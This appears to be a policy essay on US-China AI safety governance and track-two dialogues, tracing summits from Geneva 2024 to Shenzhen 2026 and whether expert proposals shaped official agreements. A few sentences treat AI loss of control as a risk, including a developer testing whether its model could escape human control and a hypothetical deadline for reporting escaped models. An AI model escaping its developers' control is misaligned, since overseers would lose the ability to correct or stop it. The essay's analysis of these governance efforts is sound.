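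Regulators' concerns have since moved closer to Tse's. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from September 2026, explicitly covers loss of control, and officials have announced plans to legislate on AI's full life cycle, according to the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke (*The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The national cybersecurity standards committee has created a working group on AI safety. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank that tests models, added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

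Ng's *AI Policy in China* sorts the country's policies into layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. Most of the measures against loss of control are still near the voluntary end. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invites companies to register for the evaluations. By July 2025, 22 companies had signed a set of safety commitments, but Concordia found that they gave only generic accounts of how they carried out the commitments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* also reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

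China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is similarly limited. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews, finds that the association, launched in February 2025, mainly represents China abroad. It showed few signs of testing models itself, although some of its member institutions do. The paper's account of its origins bears more on whether unofficial contacts change policy. It reports that a small group of Chinese experts, including Xue Lan and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, took up ideas about catastrophic risk partly through foreign meetings and statements, then built an institution that the government was willing to back.

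This is better evidence of influence than a newsletter or a forum, since it follows particular people over several years. But the foreign contacts included Bletchley, an official summit, so the influence cannot be attributed only to unofficial talks. Singer and colleagues also suspect that Beijing backed the association mostly because it wanted a seat in international discussions.

Chinese developers were slower to change than regulators. In December 2025 Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was sharing more about how it assessed risks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) still found gaps in what companies disclosed. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026 that found only 3.6 percent (about 31) came with a safety report from the developer.

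Several companies did more in the autumn of 2026. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, the first from a major Chinese AI company to include outside tests of frontier risks. DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its latest Kimi model. Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 and released it in stages. Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed, although a company may also do that to make money. These steps support Tse's argument better than most of the evidence he had in 2025, because the companies gave something up to take them and they concern the dangers he means. But they are only weeks old, and the companies could abandon them if their next models fall behind schedule.

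Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and that Washington should combine a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure through export controls. Tse's article doesn't refute this, since a government can regulate AI strictly at home and still bargain cynically abroad. But the controls McGuire wants to tighten are among the measures that Xiao Qian blames for making dialogue harder.

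The hardest test is whether China would accept limits on its most advanced models. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) recounts that when American AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Thorbecke writes that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. So the researchers who questioned Ng in October already had a discouraging answer from Beijing. They also had one from Washington, since Trump had said before meeting Xi that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Tse is right that China takes AI safety seriously, but so far it has not been willing to slow down.

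### The other exchanges

Concordia also keeps a database of dialogues run by other organisations. By May 2024 it had found eight track-two or track-1.5 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, only two of which focused on frontier AI. The participants were mainly foreign-policy and military experts, with fewer scientists and people from industry. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are multinational meetings of leading scientists, who have published joint statements calling for red lines on AI. The Financial Times reported that American AI companies met Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023.

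The most detailed public text from this group of exchanges comes from the digital-economy dialogue run by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. At its eighth meeting, in October 2025, the American and Chinese delegations urged their governments to agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. They wanted official talks on AI safety to begin with compatible testing methods, which they thought more realistic than uniform standards. They also proposed a high-level dialogue among leading AI laboratories and safety experts on loss of control over AI, shielded from changes in relations between the two governments.

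The promise not to attack data centres is distinctive enough to look for in later official agreements, but the text contains 20 recommendations, so a few would probably resemble later policy by chance. Some of the recommendations also suit the delegates' own industries. For example, the Chinese team included the executive secretary of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and the two sides jointly recommended permits for chips with no national security implications.

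A separate track-1.5 dialogue, which began in 2023, held its third meeting in Beijing on 25 August 2026. Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks met an American group that included the Asia Society, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), which summarised a report by Chinese state television. AI was only one subject on an agenda that covered political trust, trade and technology.

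Two American participants told NPR about further exchanges for *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). Scott Kennedy has taken part in an economic dialogue at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, attended several meetings on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026.

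| Exchange | Hosts and participants | Subject | Public result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital-economy dialogue, eighth meeting, Beijing, October 2025 | National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and China-U.S. Green Fund; former officials, scholars and industry figures | Chips, AI, 5G and 6G | Agreed text with 20 recommendations |
| Economic dialogue | CSIS; experts from both countries | Economics, including AI | Kennedy's general description |
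| Track-1.5 dialogue, third meeting, Beijing, August 2026 | Chinese agencies, local authorities and think tanks; Asia Society and other Americans | Political trust, trade, AI and other technology | Chinese state television report |
| Shanghai and Beijing meetings, summer 2026 | Sacks and other experts | AI | Sacks's general description |
| Geneva meetings, 2023 | American AI companies and Chinese experts | AI | Financial Times report |

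Sacks called the summer meetings "very substantive" and said people spoke more candidly because they did not have to reach a public consensus. She sensed that both countries feel vulnerable to AI. If she is right about candour, the meetings that leave the least evidence may be some of the most useful, and a public record like the digital-economy text will omit much of what participants learned.

Kennedy described a more modest benefit, a "road map" of each side's views and likely reactions. An official could use it without adopting any of the dialogue's proposals, which would make the dialogue's influence almost impossible to trace.

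## What official texts and participants' accounts show about influence on governments

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had met at least nine times by then, so Geneva is a good place to look for evidence that unofficial dialogues prepare officials for their own talks. The talks produced no agreement, and the Biden administration never held a second round.

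### Geneva, May 2024

At the Woodside summit in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The anonymous member of the Thailand group thought track-two dialogues had put AI on the agenda, but officials had their own reasons to discuss it. Both governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety two weeks earlier. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that American and Chinese representatives spent months preparing the Woodside commitment.

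Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation to Geneva. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the United States brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme dangers in detail, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

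The two governments issued no joint statement, and their separate readouts showed different priorities. The American readout focused on safety and risk management and included concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. In its own readout, China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and favoured a leading role for the United Nations. According to China-US Focus, the Chinese delegates also proposed joint research projects, which Washington was unlikely to accept while it was trying to keep advanced chips out of China. Singer adds that in 2024 the United States rejected the idea of easing chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments.

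Two years later, on Brookings' podcast, Ryan Hass called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" because the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the likely result. Hass helps run an unofficial dialogue, so he has some incentive to criticize the official one, but Singer's account and the readouts support his description.

Five weeks before Geneva, Kahl and Hass published the three shared understandings about weapons, and the teams had begun to compare definitions. This gave officials material they could use, but it was little help in a meeting about AI safety and export controls. It would have been more useful to defence officials, and a month after Geneva China-US Focus was still suggesting that future rounds might include the defence departments.

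The track two talks had not settled the dispute over chips either, because experts cannot lift export controls. Participants could have warned American officials that the subject would come up. Xiao has said that each round of sanctions made the unofficial talks harder, so the American experts had probably heard the complaint many times. Perhaps they passed it on and officials went ahead anyway. Someone with authority still had to agree the agenda in advance, and apparently no one did.

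### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met again on 16 November 2024, in Lima, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This time both governments' readouts included the point, in closely matching terms. The two leaders also agreed that militaries should develop AI prudently and responsibly, but that wording is too vague to rule anything out.

Like the experts' version, the Lima statement does not cover software that detects an attack or recommends a response. The United States had already gone further in October 2022, when it promised in its Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing a president's decision, as well as for carrying it out. Under that policy, a person should assess any warning of incoming missiles before it reaches the president.

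Sun Chenghao suggests filling the gap in Xiao and colleagues' June 2026 report by having experts divide nuclear decisions into steps and identify what could go wrong at each one. The two governments would then agree on red lines. Sun thinks AI may also have benefits in nuclear systems, so some steps would presumably stay open to it. Verification would be harder, because an inspector would need to see inside the other country's command system to confirm that a human controls a launch. Sun doubts that either country will be open about its nuclear forces any time soon.

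### Did track two make Lima possible?

Three people with ties to the unofficial talks have linked them to the Lima statement, but their claims differ. Kahl's was the most modest. He said at Brookings' January 2025 webinar that the dialogue had revealed agreement on human control of nuclear launches, and that the participants were proud to see the presidents endorse it. Jack Shanahan told NPR that the statement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue" in track two. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said at the webinar that the progress on nuclear weapons came from publishing the glossary.

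Forrest's claim is the easiest to reject. The teams published the glossary less than three months before Lima, and the first six terms they worked on concern subjects such as autonomy and lethality, with none about nuclear command.

Kahl's claim is mostly about the order of events, and he is right that the experts' agreement was public well before Lima. But the US government had adopted the principle in 2022, when Kahl was running the Pentagon's policy office and before he led the American team in the dialogue. The American team may therefore have taken the idea from the government. The teams had been meeting since 2019, so an early round could conceivably have influenced the 2022 review, but none of the three men claims that it did.

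American officials also raised the matter directly. On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms-control official, said publicly that the United States, Britain and France had committed to human control of nuclear weapons, and urged China and Russia to do the same.

The main change between 2022 and Lima was that Beijing became willing to affirm the principle jointly with Washington. A strong case that track-two talks contributed would therefore need evidence of what happened inside the Chinese government. Unofficial talks could have had influence there. China had long resisted nuclear talks with the United States, and in July 2024 it suspended official arms-control consultations over American arms sales to Taiwan, but experts could still meet. A Chinese participant who had already accepted the principle could have told a ministry that China would give up little by affirming it, since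 it required no inspections and no change to Chinese forces.

This account is plausible, but Kahl, Shanahan and Forrest cannot confirm it, because none of them was in a position to see how Beijing decided. Sun was better placed and has the same interest in the dialogue's reputation, but does not make this claim. Sun describes Geneva and Lima as steps taken by the two governments, and calls track two a "supplementary channel" that can eventually support official talks. Sun's description does not rule out a contribution from the dialogue, because a scholar in Beijing has good reason to credit Xi.

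Shanahan's "only" goes well beyond this evidence. Washington already had the policy and was asking Beijing to adopt it, so Lima could have happened without any unofficial meetings. The meetings may have made it easier or quicker, but showing even that would require an account of how the discussions reached government, like the one Sarah Beran gave for military contacts, and there is none for Lima.

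### The official talks of 2026

Trump and Xi said after their 2025 meeting in Busan that they would pursue cooperation on AI. But the next official step came in May 2026, when they agreed in Beijing to hold a dialogue between the two governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. That summer, Hass advised the governments to agree on an agenda before they met. He thought AI-assisted cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure were the most pressing subjects.

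The work went ahead through the trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, and their teams also discussed AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent told CNBC afterward that the two sides had agreed to open a hotline for AI security incidents. ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) reported his remarks on 21 September, two days before Xi's state visit to Washington began, so officials had settled the main result before the leaders met.

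At the end of the visit, the governments announced the dialogue and the AI incident channel in separate texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Their accounts of the three summits differ in ways that matter more as the year goes on:

| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors | The governments will hold a dialogue on AI |
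| Washington, September | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, next exchange "by November 2026"; channel for SI incidents | China–US AI Dialogue, next exchange "in November 2026"; channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | Both leaders agreed that humans should be involved in major military decisions | Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI stays under human control |

The White House said in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text still uses "AI". This difference is harmless, but it is a reason to be careful when only one government reports what both leaders agreed.

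Both September texts describe the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on "risks and benefits". That wording is broad enough that an American delegation could raise hacking and a Chinese one could raise chips, so it postpones the problem that made the Geneva talks fail. The two countries' concerns had not converged much. Shortly before the September summit, NPR described American officials as worried about cyber vulnerabilities and loss of control, and Chinese officials as thinking about regime stability and making their own hardware.

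The incident channel was just as vaguely defined. Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to include exchanges on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

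Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, listed some of the decisions the governments still had to make: which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share and what to do if one side failed to report. First they would have to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which the Brookings and CISS glossaries show will be difficult.

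The commentary is also unusual because its author had spoken to central participants in track-two dialogues and to someone involved on the Chinese negotiating side. One topic it suggests, sorting AI risks into tiers, was on the agenda of the Brookings–Tsinghua meeting in Dubai a year earlier. But the author does not attribute the topic to any of these people, and Chinese developers and regulators were grading AI risks anyway.

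It is unclear whether the dialogue held its promised November session. Bessent had spoken of the Shenzhen summit as a chance to advance the dialogue, so the governments might count their discussions there as that session. But a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published five days after the summit, still described the next round as set for November, which suggests that the summit was not the session.

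In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi seem to have gone beyond what was agreed in Lima. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He then narrowed this, saying that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". If a general ordered an invasion and drones then chose every target themselves, the narrow version might permit it, but the broad one would not.

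The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. In it, Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that the technology "always remains under human control". The understanding therefore rests on one American official's account of a private conversation, whereas both governments published the Lima statement. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

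Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. The leaders still discussed AI, perhaps because nothing they agreed on required concessions from either country.

### Two CISS proposals compared with the agreements

CISS published its report in June 2026, between the Beijing and Washington summits, and two of its proposals resemble what the governments later announced. Xiao suggested stronger "communication channels regarding major AI incidents" because she worried that a government might mistake a malfunction for an attack, especially as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand. The two governments agreed to set up the incident channel three months after the report came out.

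The idea was not new. China-US Focus had discussed an AI incidents hotline in June 2024, and doubted its value because earlier US–China crisis lines had worked badly. Kahl proposed procedures for communicating about military AI failures in 2025, and Cai Cuihong wanted the two countries to exchange incident reports. Xiao's proposal also lacks distinctive details that could be traced to official policy. If she had suggested a 24-hour deadline for reporting any model that escaped its developer's control, and officials had adopted the same deadline, her essay would be a much more likely source.

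Chinese officials' thinking could also have influenced Xiao's essay. She wrote it shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing, when officials were presumably working out their positions on AI. If she knew what they were considering, she may have been explaining to foreign readers an idea that Beijing already favoured.

Sun proposed extending human control beyond nuclear weapons to "other strategic systems with high deterrence potential", and suggested that track-two experts begin by defining which systems those are. Bessent's account of Shenzhen also goes beyond nuclear weapons, but its category depends on the scale of the action rather than the type of weapon. An attack on a single early-warning satellite might involve a strategic system without being a major military operation, while a large amphibious landing would be a major operation even if it used only ordinary weapons.

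An official who had borrowed Sun's idea would probably have kept more of it, and the two governments' existing policies on autonomous weapons are at least as likely a source. Sun also wanted Britain, France and Russia to adopt the Lima principle, but Britain and France had endorsed it before Lima. Russia would be harder to persuade, though Trump and Xi now have at least a forum where they could ask Vladimir Putin to adopt it. The three leaders announced agreements on nuclear risks on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

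Other groups could point to similar matches. Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing models resembles a recommendation from the digital-economy dialogue run by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, and he announced it in a speech to that committee. But Singer had recommended the same thing in May, as had Cai, and Bessent's own staff could have thought of it. Proposals without a match also count as evidence. Sun's essay alone proposes joint work on unemployment, climate monitoring, smart agriculture and digital education, while the September announcements on AI included only a dialogue and a channel.

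In September the governments also promised to speed up their work on military crisis communications, the subject of Kahl's 2025 proposal for verifying voices and texts on crisis lines. The next agreement in this area may reveal more about the dialogues' influence. If it includes a safeguard against deepfaked calls, it would be worth asking the negotiators where the idea came from.
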